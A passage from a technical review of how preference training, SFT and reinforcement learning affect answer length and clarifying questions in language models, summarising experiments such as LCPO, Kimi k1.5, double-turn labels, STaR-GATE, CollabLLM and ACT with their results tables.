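|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 167 | 8.4% | 326 | 38.3% |
| DPO | 235 | 12.6% | 393 | 40.2% |
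| Length margin | 155 | 12.2% | 318 | 41.1% |
| Down-sampled | 200 | 14.6% | 368 | 40.8% |
| Length-desensitised | 144 | 16.8% | 308 | 44.0% |

The length-desensitised loss did best, but it had an advantage because the researchers tried ten values of its factor and list only one setting for each rival. Across all six models, its answers were 8 to 38 per cent shorter than DPO's on the study's benchmarks. The comparison with the starting model matters more to a developer who wants brevity, and on AlpacaEval 2 the answers were only 1 to 14 per cent shorter than those the models wrote before preference training. These corrections mostly keep preference training from making answers longer, and are a weak way to shorten the answers of a model that already writes too much.

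Correcting for length can also go too far. SimPO, another variant, divides each answer's log probability by its length and uses no frozen copy. When Lu and colleagues used it to train a small Pythia model on dialogue, the model's answers shrank to an average of 15 tokens. In one example, the model wrote "Sure!" where the preferred reply in the data was "I'll give you the links". GPT-4 still preferred the SimPO model's answers to the SFT model's 79 per cent of the time. Automated judges often favour longer answers, but in a forced choice they can also pick an answer that omits what the user asked for.

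### Shortening reasoning traces

Much of the direct evidence on shortening comes from reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace before the final answer that a user reads. Developers want shorter traces mainly to save computation, and they can tell when they have cut too much because the final answers are wrong more often.

*Self-training* is a simple way to shorten traces with demonstrations alone. In *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), the model attempts each training question several times, and the researchers fine-tune it on the shortest correct attempt for each question. If they had kept the shortest attempts across all questions, easy questions would have dominated the data, because hard ones may need longer reasoning. The demonstrations show a length suited to each question, even though nobody judged what that length should be.

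*Kimi k1.5* (2025), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes "long2short" methods, which transfer the abilities of a model with long traces to one with short traces. The methods include a length penalty and model merging, which combines the weights of two models. The blogger morluto explains two further steps. In one, developers use DPO with the shortest correct response as the preferred response and longer responses, including correct ones, as the rejected responses. In the other, they follow ordinary reinforcement learning with a second round of training that uses a stronger length penalty and a much lower limit on response length.

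The long-trace version of Kimi k1.5 scored 96.2 on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, and 77.5 on the harder AIME competition problems. The short-trace version scored 94.6 and 60.8. Brevity evidently lowers accuracy more on problems that need more working. These scores are for finished models, so they can't be used to rank the separate methods.

Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*, provide a more direct comparison. They had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model attempt each training problem 16 times and kept the problems it solved every time. For each of these, they used the shortest attempt as the chosen answer and the longest as the rejected one. They then trained copies of the model on this easy set with different methods, including their own, length controlled preference optimisation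 (LCPO), which compares the average probability per token in the two answers and uses no frozen copy of the model. The last row of the table shows a model that other researchers trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems efficiently.

| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 4,223 | 88.1% | 558 |
| SFT | 87.0% | 3,467 | 85.0% | 419 |
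| ORPO | 90.0% | 2,908 | 85.4% | 467 |
| DPO | 90.4% | 2,601 | 88.0% | 464 |
| LCPO | 92.0% | 1,813 | 89.8% | 483 |
| RL for efficient reasoning | 90.2% | 2,413 | 88.9% | 484 |

On MATH-500, DPO removed 38 per cent of the tokens and SFT removed 18 per cent. SFT also lost more accuracy, about 26 problems out of 500 compared with nine for DPO. On GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, SFT shortened the traces most but lost three points of accuracy, while DPO lost almost none. This is good evidence that contrasting short and long attempts can teach brevity better than short attempts alone. It fits the earlier argument that SFT trains a model to match its examples, while DPO can push it further in the direction the pairs show, because even the shortest of a model's own attempts is something it already writes.

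LCPO's lead over the other methods is harder to interpret. It ran for 50 steps and the others for 350, and longer training may have hurt some of them. The reinforcement learning row comes from a different dataset of about 25,000 problems, so the comparison with it is not controlled. Still, LCPO used about 400 pairs and did better on both sets, which casts doubt on the idea that scoring a model's own answers is always worth the extra computation.

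DPO did well here even though the chosen attempt was always the shorter one, a pattern that ruined the Tülu model in the experiment by Lu and colleagues. One likely reason is that the DeepSeek model wrote both attempts and both were correct, so the pairs differed mainly in length and stayed close to what the model would write anyway. UltraFeedback's answers differ in many ways besides length. The two experiments also used different models and tests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

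### Letting a program choose the shorter answer

In the trace experiments, a program, not a person, chose the preferred attempt by checking that it was correct and shorter. For user-facing answers, a developer can skip even the correctness check. Thinking Machines' developer documentation page *Learning from Preferences* presents a training example called "Shorter", which uses reinforcement learning on pairwise preferences to make a model's responses shorter, and counting tokens is enough to decide such a comparison.

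Suppose the model writes four answers to the bread question, with 2, 40, 90 and 150 words, and the reward for each is the share of the other three that are longer. The rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, so "Starch recrystallises" again gets the highest reward. Four answers of 40, 41, 42 and 43 words would get the same four rewards, so the incentive to cut words doesn't weaken as answers get shorter. With a penalty per word, those four answers would have nearly equal scores.

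Such a program produces preference pairs, but the only information in them is the rule "shorter is better". How the answers were ranked matters more here than whether a developer has pairs. The program could compare only answers that pass a check of their content, as in the trace experiments. In mathematics, answers can be checked against a known result, but for the bread question somebody has to write the check.

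### What sufficed for each goal

For a fixed length, demonstrations should be enough. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, plain examples in a prompt nearly halved the length of a base model's answers without any training. A reward with a target length can also work. With a target of 250 tokens, Singhal and colleagues' length formula raised the average answer on Stack from 203 tokens to 252. On the other datasets, answers fell short of the target with the drift penalty and exceeded it without the penalty.

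A model can learn to write to a fixed length and still perform worse, because problems need solutions of different lengths. L1-Exact is a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning to follow a token limit in the prompt. In tests by Hong, Liu and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter version averaged between 3,337 and 3,712 tokens on all six mathematics benchmarks. Without this training, the averages ranged from 558 on GSM8K, a set of easy school problems, to 13,411 on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. With it, the GSM8K solutions became six times as long, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 51 to 21 per cent.

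Ranking answers automatically by length was enough to make them *shorter than now*, at least for reasoning traces. SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning all reduced length without human comparisons, and preference training lost the least accuracy. A result from Hong, Liu and colleagues suggests that their pairs taught the model little besides length. They repeated LCPO on problems that the model had failed in all 16 attempts, so every chosen answer was wrong. Traces on MATH-500 still shrank from 4,223 tokens to 3,130, and accuracy stayed at 92.0 per cent. A developer who wants shorter user-facing answers could also rank them by length, but would need a separate check for missing content.

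The trace experiments also offer some evidence that training can achieve the hardest goal, answers as short as their content allows. Before LCPO, the DeepSeek model wrote more on the easiest level of MATH-500 than on the next two. Afterwards, average length rose with difficulty, and accuracy held up at each level. Choosing the shortest correct attempt for each problem apparently taught the model to adjust its length, with a test of correctness replacing human preferences.

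For answers that users read, the closest result is an experiment by Singhal and colleagues on balanced data. They removed preference pairs until, at each length difference, the chosen answer was longer exactly as often as it was shorter, then repeated the reward modelling and reinforcement learning. On Stack, answers fell to 148 tokens, compared with 203 after SFT and 257 after ordinary reinforcement learning, although nobody had told the model to be brief. The simulated judges preferred them to the ordinary model's answers 57 per cent of the time. Upvotes on technical answers contain information about quality, and the reward model could learn from it once length no longer predicted which answer was preferred.

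This worked on only one of the three datasets. On WebGPT, balancing reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, scores correlated with length almost as strongly as before. Human or crowd preferences can therefore teach a model to be concise without making it less useful, but only if they carry a clear enough signal about content.

The missing experiment would train three copies of one model on the same ordinary user questions, some of which need 40 words and some 400. The first would learn by SFT from the shortest answers that people judged sufficient. The second would learn by DPO from pairs in which those answers are preferred to longer or insufficient ones. The third would learn by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines a sufficiency check and a length penalty. The people who asked the questions would then report whether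 they got what they needed and whether they wanted a longer or shorter answer, with separate results for the two kinds of question. Average length and a model's ratings can't replace those reports, because an uninformative reply such as "Sure!" can score well on both.

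## Clarifying questions: judging the reply or the conversation that follows

A rater comparing two answers about stale bread can see how long each one is and what it leaves out. But when one response guesses what the user meant by a question about driving licences and the other asks "Which licence, and in which country?", the rater is comparing a finished answer with an unfinished one. The value of the clarifying question depends on how the user replies and what the assistant does with the reply, neither of which has happened when the rater compares them.

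### When a question is worth asking

Let $p$ be the chance that a guess gives the user what they wanted, $q$ the chance that an answer after a clarifying question does, and $c$ the cost of the question to the user, on the same scale. Guessing is worth $p$ on average and asking is worth $q-c$, so asking pays when

$$q - c > p$$

The earlier condition, $c < 1-p$, is the special case in which the answer after a question is always right. Suppose $q = 0.9$ and $c = 0.1$, so asking is worth 0.8. If 55 per cent of people who ask about renewing a licence mean a driving licence, guessing "driving" is worth 0.55, so the assistant should ask. If 90 per cent mean a driving licence, the guess is worth 0.9, so the assistant should answer.

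A rater may be able to estimate $p$ and $c$ fairly well from knowing what people usually want and how much they dislike being asked. But $q$ depends on the model. Suppose the model answers questions about driving licences well but questions about fishing licences very badly, so that $q$ is only 0.6. Asking is then worth 0.5, slightly less than guessing, which is worth $p = 0.55$. The correct label is now reversed, even though the rater sees the same two replies as before.

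*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) reports a case where $q$ is no higher than $p$. The task is to work out what an ambiguous phrase refers to, and each question lowers the reward. A method that asked questions reached an accuracy of 78.2 per cent and an average reward of 0.486, compared with 79.2 per cent and 0.584 for a model that never asked. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark that also penalises turns, reports that the reasoning model K2-Think V2 had a fairly high success rate but a strongly negative reward, because it took too many turns.

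Even experts find it hard to judge clarifying questions in isolation. For *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018), pairs of technical experts chose the best clarifying question for each of a set of technical posts, from candidates that included the one originally asked. Both experts picked the original question for only 20 per cent of the posts, though at least one did for 72 per cent. Often there was no single right choice, since both experts accepted more than two of the questions as valid for about 85 per cent of the posts.

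Taking a vote among raters can make things worse. Suppose 100 raters each judge the licence replies by what they would have meant themselves. The 55 who meant a driving licence choose the answer because it is correct for them, while the other 45 find it useless and choose the question. The majority vote goes to guessing, which serves 55 people, even though asking would serve 90.

### Labels that wait for the next answer

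A single-turn label records which reply a rater prefers before the conversation continues. For a double-turn label, the rater answers the clarifying question and reads the assistant's next message before choosing. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) proposed double-turn labels and tested them with simulated users in place of human raters.

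The study used NQ-Open, a collection of real Google searches for which up to five annotators had each found an answer in Wikipedia. Each distinct answer represented one simulated user who wanted it. For each search, a model wrote six candidate clarifying questions. Each simulated user replied to each question, and another model used the reply to give a final answer. A question's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted. A direct answer's score was the share of users whose wanted answer it matched. Ties between a question and a direct answer went to the direct answer.

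Suppose the licence request comes from two users, one with each kind of licence. The guess helps one of them, while a good question helps both, so the question becomes the chosen reply. If the model would still give wrong advice about fishing licences after asking, each reply helps one user, and the tie is resolved in favour of the guess. The label therefore contains the information about $q$ that a single-turn rater lacks.

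The label contains less information about $c$, the penalty for asking. The tie rule discourages questions that help nobody, but a question that helps slightly still wins. If a guess would serve 85 per cent of users and a question 90 per cent, the label favours the question, although at $c = 0.1$ the guess is better. A developer could correct this by subtracting $c$ from the question's score before comparing. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) mentions that some other training methods include a penalty for asking. *SpeakRL* (2025) calls it uncertain whether rewarding outcomes alone leads to useful questions.

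The labels can also be based on a wrong value of $p$, because each distinct answer counts as one user, so a rare meaning has the same weight as a common one. If 95 per cent of real users meant a driving licence and 5 per cent a fishing licence, the simulation would still count the guess as right half the time.

### Which question to ask

Zhang and colleagues trained the pretrained models Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. They avoided the instruction-tuned versions, which had already seen the NQ-Open data. They began with SFT on 8,000 clarifying questions written by GPT-4. They then sampled six questions per search from the resulting model and used DPO to train it to prefer the better ones.

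The test set was 1,960 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which annotators marked NQ-Open questions as ambiguous or not and listed the answers to each reading. They marked 1,172 of the test questions as ambiguous, with an average of 3.7 answers each. GPT-4 simulated the users during testing. The table gives F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if the system's answers are correct and cover all the answers that users expected. When the system asked a clarifying question, its answer counted only if it was right for the user who had given that reply.

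| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks: SFT on answers | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks: SFT on questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks: DPO, single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks: DPO, double-turn labels by answer probability | 27.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| Always asks: DPO, double-turn labels by correct answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

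Labels based on correct final answers beat the single-turn reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points. The comparison is well controlled in one respect, since all three DPO methods ranked the same candidate questions and the same separate model wrote the final answers. The single-turn reward model improved on SFT by 2.4 points for Llama 2 but made almost no difference for the other two models.

The result is weaker evidence about human raters, because the single-turn reward model was Starling, a general-purpose model trained on AI feedback rather than human judgements. The double-turn labels also used the annotated answers that the test scores against, which gave them an advantage besides seeing the next turn. Both responses in every pair were questions, so the results show which labels better identify a good question, but not whether single-turn labels favour answering over asking.

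Using the next turn to label questions wasn't always enough, either. One version of the double-turn labels ranked questions by the probability the model assigned to the expected answers after the user's reply. With Llama 3, this version did nearly as well as the best method, but with Llama 2 it did worse than the single-turn reward model.

Some of the improvement probably came from hints in the users' replies. Asking helped even on unambiguous test questions, where Llama 2 scored 25.4 when it answered directly, 31.0 when SFT had taught it to ask, and 38.3 after DPO with the best labels. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find correct answers in general, but in one of their examples the user's reply gave away part of the answer. When a user asked when the film *Sea of Monsters* came out, the model asked whether they meant the 2013 or the 2022 release.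 The simulated user, which had been given the expected answer of 7 August 2013, chose 2013. The model then gave the right date, while the model that answered directly had said 2010. The researchers discarded replies that contained the whole expected answer, but this one contained only the year, and a real user who knew the year would have had less need to ask.

In another example, a user asked who had won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2014, and the model replied by asking which individual or organisation had won it. A person would probably have given up on the assistant at that point, but the simulated user specified the individuals, and the model correctly named two winners instead of one.

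The training data may have encouraged such questions. Only about 10 per cent of the training searches in NQ-Open have more than one distinct answer, so most labels must have come from a single simulated user. In those cases there was no second meaning to distinguish, and a question could be preferred only if the user's reply helped the model find the one expected answer. In other examples, the model asked the kind of question a developer would hope for. Asked when "the queen" became queen of England, it asked which queen, then gave the right dates for Victoria and Elizabeth II.

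### Whether to ask at all

A useful assistant has to decide whether to ask a clarifying question or answer directly. Zhang and colleagues trained another set of models on demonstrations of both, then used DPO on pairs drawn from the six questions and a direct answer. An average of 1 turn means the model always answered directly, and an average of 2 means it always asked.

| Training | Llama 2: turns | F1 | Llama 3: turns | F1 | Gemma: turns | F1 |
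|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.12 | 21.3 | 1.40 | 28.2 | 1.43 | 20.3 |
| DPO, double-turn labels | 1.56 | 24.3 | 1.57 | 29.1 | 1.61 | 24.6 |

DPO on preference pairs raised the share of cases in which Llama 2 asked a question from 12 to 56 per cent, and its F1 rose by 3 points. To test whether it asked at the right moments, the researchers kept the model and its rate of asking the same but chose at random when it would ask. With random timing, Llama 2 scored 23.4, only 0.9 points lower, and the difference for Gemma was 1.0.

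The models that choose when to ask also do worse than a random mix of the models in the previous table. If a developer sent a random 56 per cent of requests to the Llama 2 model that always asks and the rest to the one that never does, the expected F1 would be about $0.56 \times 32.8 + 0.44 \times 21.1 = 27.7$, which is 3.4 points better than the model that chooses for itself. The random mix would be 2.4 points better for Llama 3 and 4.3 for Gemma. Training one model to both ask and answer seems to have lowered F1 by more than choosing when to ask raised it. One possible reason is that the DPO pairs weren't on-policy, since the questions came from the models that always ask and the direct answers from the ones that never do.

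There is therefore good evidence that double-turn labels can teach a model what to ask, but much weaker evidence that they can teach it when to ask.

Zhang and colleagues also tried using a separate classifier to decide whether to ask a clarifying question. They fine-tuned a second copy of the base model to predict whether a question was ambiguous. For Llama 2, the classifier matched the human ambiguity labels 59.0 per cent of the time, compared with 53.7 per cent for the model trained on double-turn labels. But the final F1 was slightly lower with the classifier, at 23.9 compared with 24.3.

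The calculation above explains how this can happen. An ambiguity label indicates whether a request has several meanings, but asking is worthwhile only if $q-c$ exceeds $p$ for the particular model. If the model can't use the user's reply, $q$ is low and asking about an ambiguous request wastes a turn. If a request has a single meaning but the model is likely to get it wrong, $p$ is low and a question may still help. Human annotators can also label ambiguities that hardly matter to users. AmbigQA marks "When did the Soviet Union test its first atomic bomb?" as ambiguous, because the answer could be 29 August 1949 or 7:00 in the morning.

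Another of the study's measures supports this account. It counts a decision to answer directly as correct only when the request was unambiguous and the model's direct answer was right. The Llama 2 model trained on double-turn labels scored 61.9 per cent on this measure, and the classifier scored 57.7 per cent. Still, the difference of 0.4 in F1 is too small to be strong evidence, and the classifier was a weak baseline. Calling every test question ambiguous would have matched the human labels 59.8 per cent of the time. For Gemma the gap in F1 was larger, 24.6 against 21.7, but the classifier also asked less often, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

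Models and people may find different questions ambiguous. Half of GPT-4's 8,000 demonstration questions distinguished between readings that human annotators had found, and the other half between different answers that Llama 2 gave when it attempted the same question several times. After SFT on one half and then double-turn DPO, Llama 2 scored 25.9 with the human readings and 28.3 with its own answers. The gain from using Llama 2's answers was smaller for Gemma and Llama 3, whose own uncertainties the data didn't describe.

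These results all concern answers of a few words, which a program can compare with a list. Advice on renewing a licence would need a more elaborate check. The simulated users knew exactly what they wanted, never lost patience, and answered one question at most. The models could only guess or ask, although a short answer covering both driving and fishing licences might be better than either. When the researchers merged the asking model with the answering model, so that one network could hold the whole conversation, F1 for Llama 2 fell from 32.8 to 28.7, about what the single-turn reward model had achieved with separate networks. Llama 3 lost 1.9 points and Gemma lost 2.5.

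### How raters treat questions

Zhang and colleagues conjectured that models rarely ask clarifying questions because raters judge replies without seeing the conversation that follows. Raters may therefore prefer a complete answer that assumes too much to a question that doesn't yet give them an answer. The paper's experiments can't test this, because no human rater compared a question with an answer.

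*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. The researchers looked for recurring differences between the two replies in each pair across seven preference datasets. They trained a small network to find the differences, had a language model describe each one in words, and estimated how much it changed a reply's chance of being preferred, with length held constant. In HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons that Anthropic collected, replies that gave direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question were preferred 7 percentage points more often. This difference occurred in 24 per cent of pairs.

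A gap of 7 points means a direct answer wins about 53.5 per cent of the time. Training can magnify this slight lean. If nothing else distinguished the two replies, the optimum for DPO would multiply the odds of answering directly by 1.15 at $\beta = 1$, and by about 4 at $\beta = 0.1$.

Other findings from the same study are mixed. In HH-RLHF, replies with specific, useful details, including targeted clarifying questions, won 6 points more often, and replies that avoided a generic "tell me more" won 4 points more often. Raters may dislike vague questions more than questions as such. Asking for clarification when the request was unclear made no difference. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies to their own prompts, win rates were 3 points lower for replies that answered immediately without a clarifying question and 4 points lower for replies that asked clarifying questions or added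 caveats first. These effects are too small and inconsistent to support a general dislike of questions. Movva and colleagues also caution that they measured correlations, so these features may not have caused the raters' choices. The averages also combine ambiguous requests with clear ones, for which raters are right to prefer a direct answer.

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, found a similar preference for answers without questions in UltraFeedback, where questions appeared in 13.8 per cent of the preferred answers and 18.4 per cent of the others. But GPT-4 scored those answers, so the difference is evidence about an automated judge. The count also includes every question, even a closing offer of more help.

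The same researchers tested the effect of training on such data. They gave models the opening of a real conversation between a person in distress and a human supporter, had the models write the supporter's next message, and checked whether it asked for clarification where the human had. As they trained Mistral 7B with DPO on UltraFeedback, its agreement with the humans on when to clarify declined. But it didn't clearly ask less often, since requests for clarification made up 0.47 per cent of its messages after SFT and 0.93 per cent after DPO, a difference within the margin of error. The results for Llama 7B models trained on human preferences, including HH-RLHF, support the conjecture more. DPO reduced the rate of three behaviours (clarifying, asking follow-up questions and acknowledging what the user had said) by an average of 12.1 per cent, though that average doesn't show how much of the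 fall was in clarifying questions.

Instructions to raters may matter as much as their habits. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) instructs raters to penalise answers that are too short and omit important information, and a rater could reasonably apply that to a reply that only asks a clarifying question. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, by contrast, favoured asking for clarification when a request was confusing.

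Preference labels can't be the whole reason that models seldom ask clarifying questions. After SFT but before any preference training, the Mistral model asked for clarification less than a sixth as often as the human supporters, who did so in 3.05 per cent of their messages. In the conversations that Shaikh and colleagues used for SFT, only 11.8 per cent of the samples contained any question from the assistant. Preference pairs sampled from such a model will usually contain two guesses, and the rater's choice between them doesn't show whether the assistant should have asked.

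## Clarifying questions: whether demonstrations can teach when to ask

Demonstrations can show a model clarifying questions that it would almost never write itself, but how much more they can teach depends on the skill. A model may learn to ask questions without learning to ask useful ones, or may learn to ask useful ones without learning when they are unnecessary. For example, if a user asks how to renew a licence, the reply to "Could you tell me more?" may not include the details needed to help. "Which licence, and in which country?" is more useful because it asks for those details, but it is unnecessary if the user has already asked how to renew a British driving licence online.

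Researchers have mostly tested whether a model's questions are useful, using tasks where some information is always missing. A model that always asks can do well on these tasks, so good results don't show that a model will answer directly when no question is needed.

### Getting a model to ask

It is easy to teach a model to ask questions, but it can end up asking when it should answer. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, fine-tuned one version of Mistral 7B Instruct on questions alone, and it lost the ability to answer. Sometimes an instruction is enough to make a model ask, without any training. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instructed Llama 3.1 8B to ask follow-up and clarifying questions, and it did so even when they were unnecessary. One person who used it to write a document complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over".

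Demonstrations can also include clarifying questions that haven't been checked for quality. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) describes a training set of 10,800 responses to maths problems, some of which are missing information. This mixture gives a model a chance to learn when to ask. But for the incomplete problems, the researchers identified clarifying questions by searching for the word "clarification", which doesn't check whether the model had asked for the right information.

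### Learning from useful questions

The main version of STaR-GATE selects useful questions from the model's own attempts. The researchers combined everyday requests, such as one for a good book, with descriptions of invented people to make 25,500 prompts, 500 of them for testing. GPT-4 read each description and wrote an ideal answer for that person. The Mistral model, which hadn't seen the description, held ten conversations with a simulated user, asking up to three questions in each. The researchers kept the conversation that made the ideal answer most probable, then fine-tuned the model on the questions from that conversation and on an answer the model had written itself.

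After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the initial model's on 72 per cent of tasks. Both models had asked questions first, so asking alone doesn't explain the gain, and better questions don't seem to explain most of it. When the initial model wrote the answers for both sets of conversations, so that only the conversations differed, the trained model's conversations led to the preferred answer 57 per cent of the time after two rounds and 50 per cent after three. Andukuri and colleagues suggest that the initial model hadn't learned to use what the user told it. If so, much of the gain comes from making better use of the replies.

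STaR-GATE trains by imitation, without preference pairs, but people didn't write its demonstrations. It is filtered SFT, which resembles reinforcement learning, as explained earlier. It supports the view that imitating useful questions can work once some process has found them.

One of its variants shows that badly chosen demonstrations can do harm. The researchers fine-tuned the model on GPT-4's ideal answers instead of the model's own. Win rates fell at first, then returned to 50 per cent. GPT-4 had seen a description of the person when it wrote those answers. For example, its job interview advice for an astrophysicist called Zara mentions that sailing calms her. If the conversation never brought up sailing, a model that imitates this answer learns to invent hobbies for its users. The researchers attribute the poor results to such inventions.

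Demonstrations written with hidden information can still work if the questions make sense without it. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 to turn descriptions of people's taste in films into series of questions, from general to specific. They then trained Gemma 7B to produce the next question from the part of the description that earlier questions would have revealed. The model can sensibly ask which genres a user likes without knowing the user, because most people can answer that. It is harder to justify asking "Do you have any interest in animated musical dramas?", which Gemini wrote because one person's description listed a limited interest in them.

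In the test, a simulated user answered up to ten questions, and the researchers compared the resulting description with the true one. After SFT, the score rose from 0.40 to 0.68 on ROUGE, which measures shared wording, and from 0.28 to 0.49 on BLEU, a similar measure. This is better evidence than a comparison with reference questions would be, since two questions can look alike even if only one would elicit something the user hasn't already said. But a question can raise the score without being useful, for example if it's about special effects and the answer wouldn't change which films the system recommends. The score also didn't account for the user's time, so the test rewarded a model that kept asking.

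### When SFT made the questions worse

In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the strongest result against SFT. They used writing tasks from professionals in 25 fields. The model saw the aim of a task and some facts, but not the recommended procedure or the required contents of the document. It could ask a simulated user up to five questions. GPT-4o then wrote the document, and a judge scored it by the share of a checklist it covered.

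| Model asking the questions | Before training | After SFT | After other training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.65 (RL) |
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.57 (DPO on questions from meetings) |

Huang and colleagues conclude that SFT alone is insufficient. SFT on these dialogues didn't improve the scores, but the problem may lie in how the dialogues were written. The researchers gave a language model the whole task, including the hidden parts, and told it to write a conversation that would uncover them. A writer who knows that the user wants a fishing licence may write "Is it for sea or river fishing?", and a model trained on that question learns to ask about fishing before anyone has mentioned it. In one printed example that fits this explanation, the fine-tuned GPT-4o asks a teacher what activities "Week 2" will include, although the printed part of the task mentions no weeks.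 An earlier reply could have introduced them, so the example is only suggestive.

The RL model learned from different data. It asked its own questions, got replies from the simulated user, and received a reward of 1 whenever the reply drew on a hidden sentence. Those hidden sentences included the requirements the researchers used to make the test's checklist, so the reward closely matched what the test measured. The DPO model learned from questions that people had asked in real meetings. The DPO model's lead over the SFT version of GPT-4o could therefore come from the human questions rather than from DPO. A fairer test of SFT would fine-tune Qwen on its own questions that earned the reward, but the study did not include such a model.

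The reward also didn't discourage needless questions. A needless question earned 0, the same as stopping early, and every task had something hidden, so asking was always worth trying. The trained model's questions can be strange. In the lesson-planning task, it asks the teacher, "How can I create a flexible lesson-plan framework", which is what the teacher wanted from the assistant. The simulated user could answer because it had been given the procedure.

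Three annotators with postgraduate backgrounds compared 30 outputs. They preferred the trained model's questions 62 per cent of the time and those of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, 20 per cent of the time. But they were instructed to choose the question that would be more inspiring in a brainstorming session, and they didn't compare the RL model with the SFT one.

### Changing only the training method

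*CollabLLM* comes closer to comparing methods on the same data. For each possible reply, the researchers simulated the next few turns of the conversation, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. They scored each simulated conversation on task success and on how engaging a judge found it, minus a penalty for length. SFT used the highest-scoring replies, while DPO used pairs of higher- and lower-scoring replies from the same kind of simulation. The researchers then continued training the SFT model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the DPO model with online DPO.

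| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Documents (BLEU) | Code that passes tests | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| None, but instructed to ask | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| SFT | 35.2 | 11.7% | 13.5% |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 36.4 | 12.3% | 15.5% |
| SFT, then PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| DPO, then online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

DPO on fixed pairs slightly beat SFT on all three tasks. The maths set has only 200 problems, so a two-point lead is at most four problems. SFT did barely better than instructing the model to ask. The models that continued with PPO or online DPO did better on documents and code, although PPO slightly lowered maths accuracy. Both also had extra training.

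DPO had a clearer effect on another judge's ratings of how engaging the conversations were. On documents, the rating rose from 68 after SFT to 82 after DPO and 92 after online DPO. The reward partly favoured engaging conversations, and the higher ratings don't show whether the questions were necessary. On maths, the rating fell from 58 after SFT to 50 after DPO on fixed pairs.

Wu and colleagues also tested CollabLLM with 201 people, who each wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of three assistants. Compared with the untrained model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time people spent by 10.4 per cent, and it also saved time compared with the model instructed to ask. This is evidence that training with simulated users can help real ones. But nobody used the SFT model, so the study can't show whether demonstrations would have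 done as well. The participants also began with only a rough idea of what to write, which makes questions more likely to help.

The best comparison of SFT and DPO for teaching a model when to ask is in *Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024). They trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on conversations about financial tables. In one, the user asks for a company's total liabilities, but the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019, so the assistant should ask which year. SFT trained the model to imitate the replies in the data. DPO used the same replies as the chosen ones, and Gemini wrote a rejected reply for each, which answered if the original asked a question and asked a question if the original answered.

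The full method, action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), also samples replies from the model during training. If the model asks when it should answer, or answers when it should ask, its reply becomes the rejected one. If it makes the right choice, a simulated user continues the conversation, and the final answer determines whether the exchange counts as chosen or rejected. With 50 training conversations, the scores out of 100 were as follows.

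| Training | Choosing to ask or answer | Final answers | Final answers after a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.0 | 61.3 | 43.5 |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 74.8 | 59.1 | 40.5 |
| ACT without simulated conversations | 81.4 | 60.2 | 50.1 |
| Full ACT | 82.2 | 61.9 | 57.2 |

The first column gives equal weight to asking and answering, so a model can't do well just by choosing the more common one. DPO scored 5.8 points higher than SFT with the same chosen replies, which is good evidence that contrasting asking with answering helps a model learn when to ask. Correcting the model's own choices produced a larger gain. Full ACT was much better than SFT at choosing whether to ask or answer, but its final answers scored only 0.6 points higher.

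With more conversations, SFT also caught up with ACT on when to ask. SFT on 100 conversations scored 82.3, as good as ACT on 50, and SFT on 250 scored 86.9, slightly better than ACT on 100. In this test, then, the contrast roughly halved the number of conversations needed. That matters if conversations are expensive to collect, but demonstrations could still teach the skill. Ordinary preference pairs, in which a stronger Gemini model's replies were preferred to a weaker one's, did worse than SFT with little data, scoring 59.4 with 50 conversations and 61.3 with 100.

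### Needless questions

Chen and colleagues also tested SFT on the kind of mixture suggested earlier, with questions for ambiguous requests and answers for clear ones. They took clear requests for database queries and altered some to make them ambiguous. After SFT on 50 conversations, the model chose correctly between asking and answering 77.4 per cent of the time. This rose to 97.2 per cent with 100 conversations and 99.8 per cent with 250, so ACT had little room to do better.

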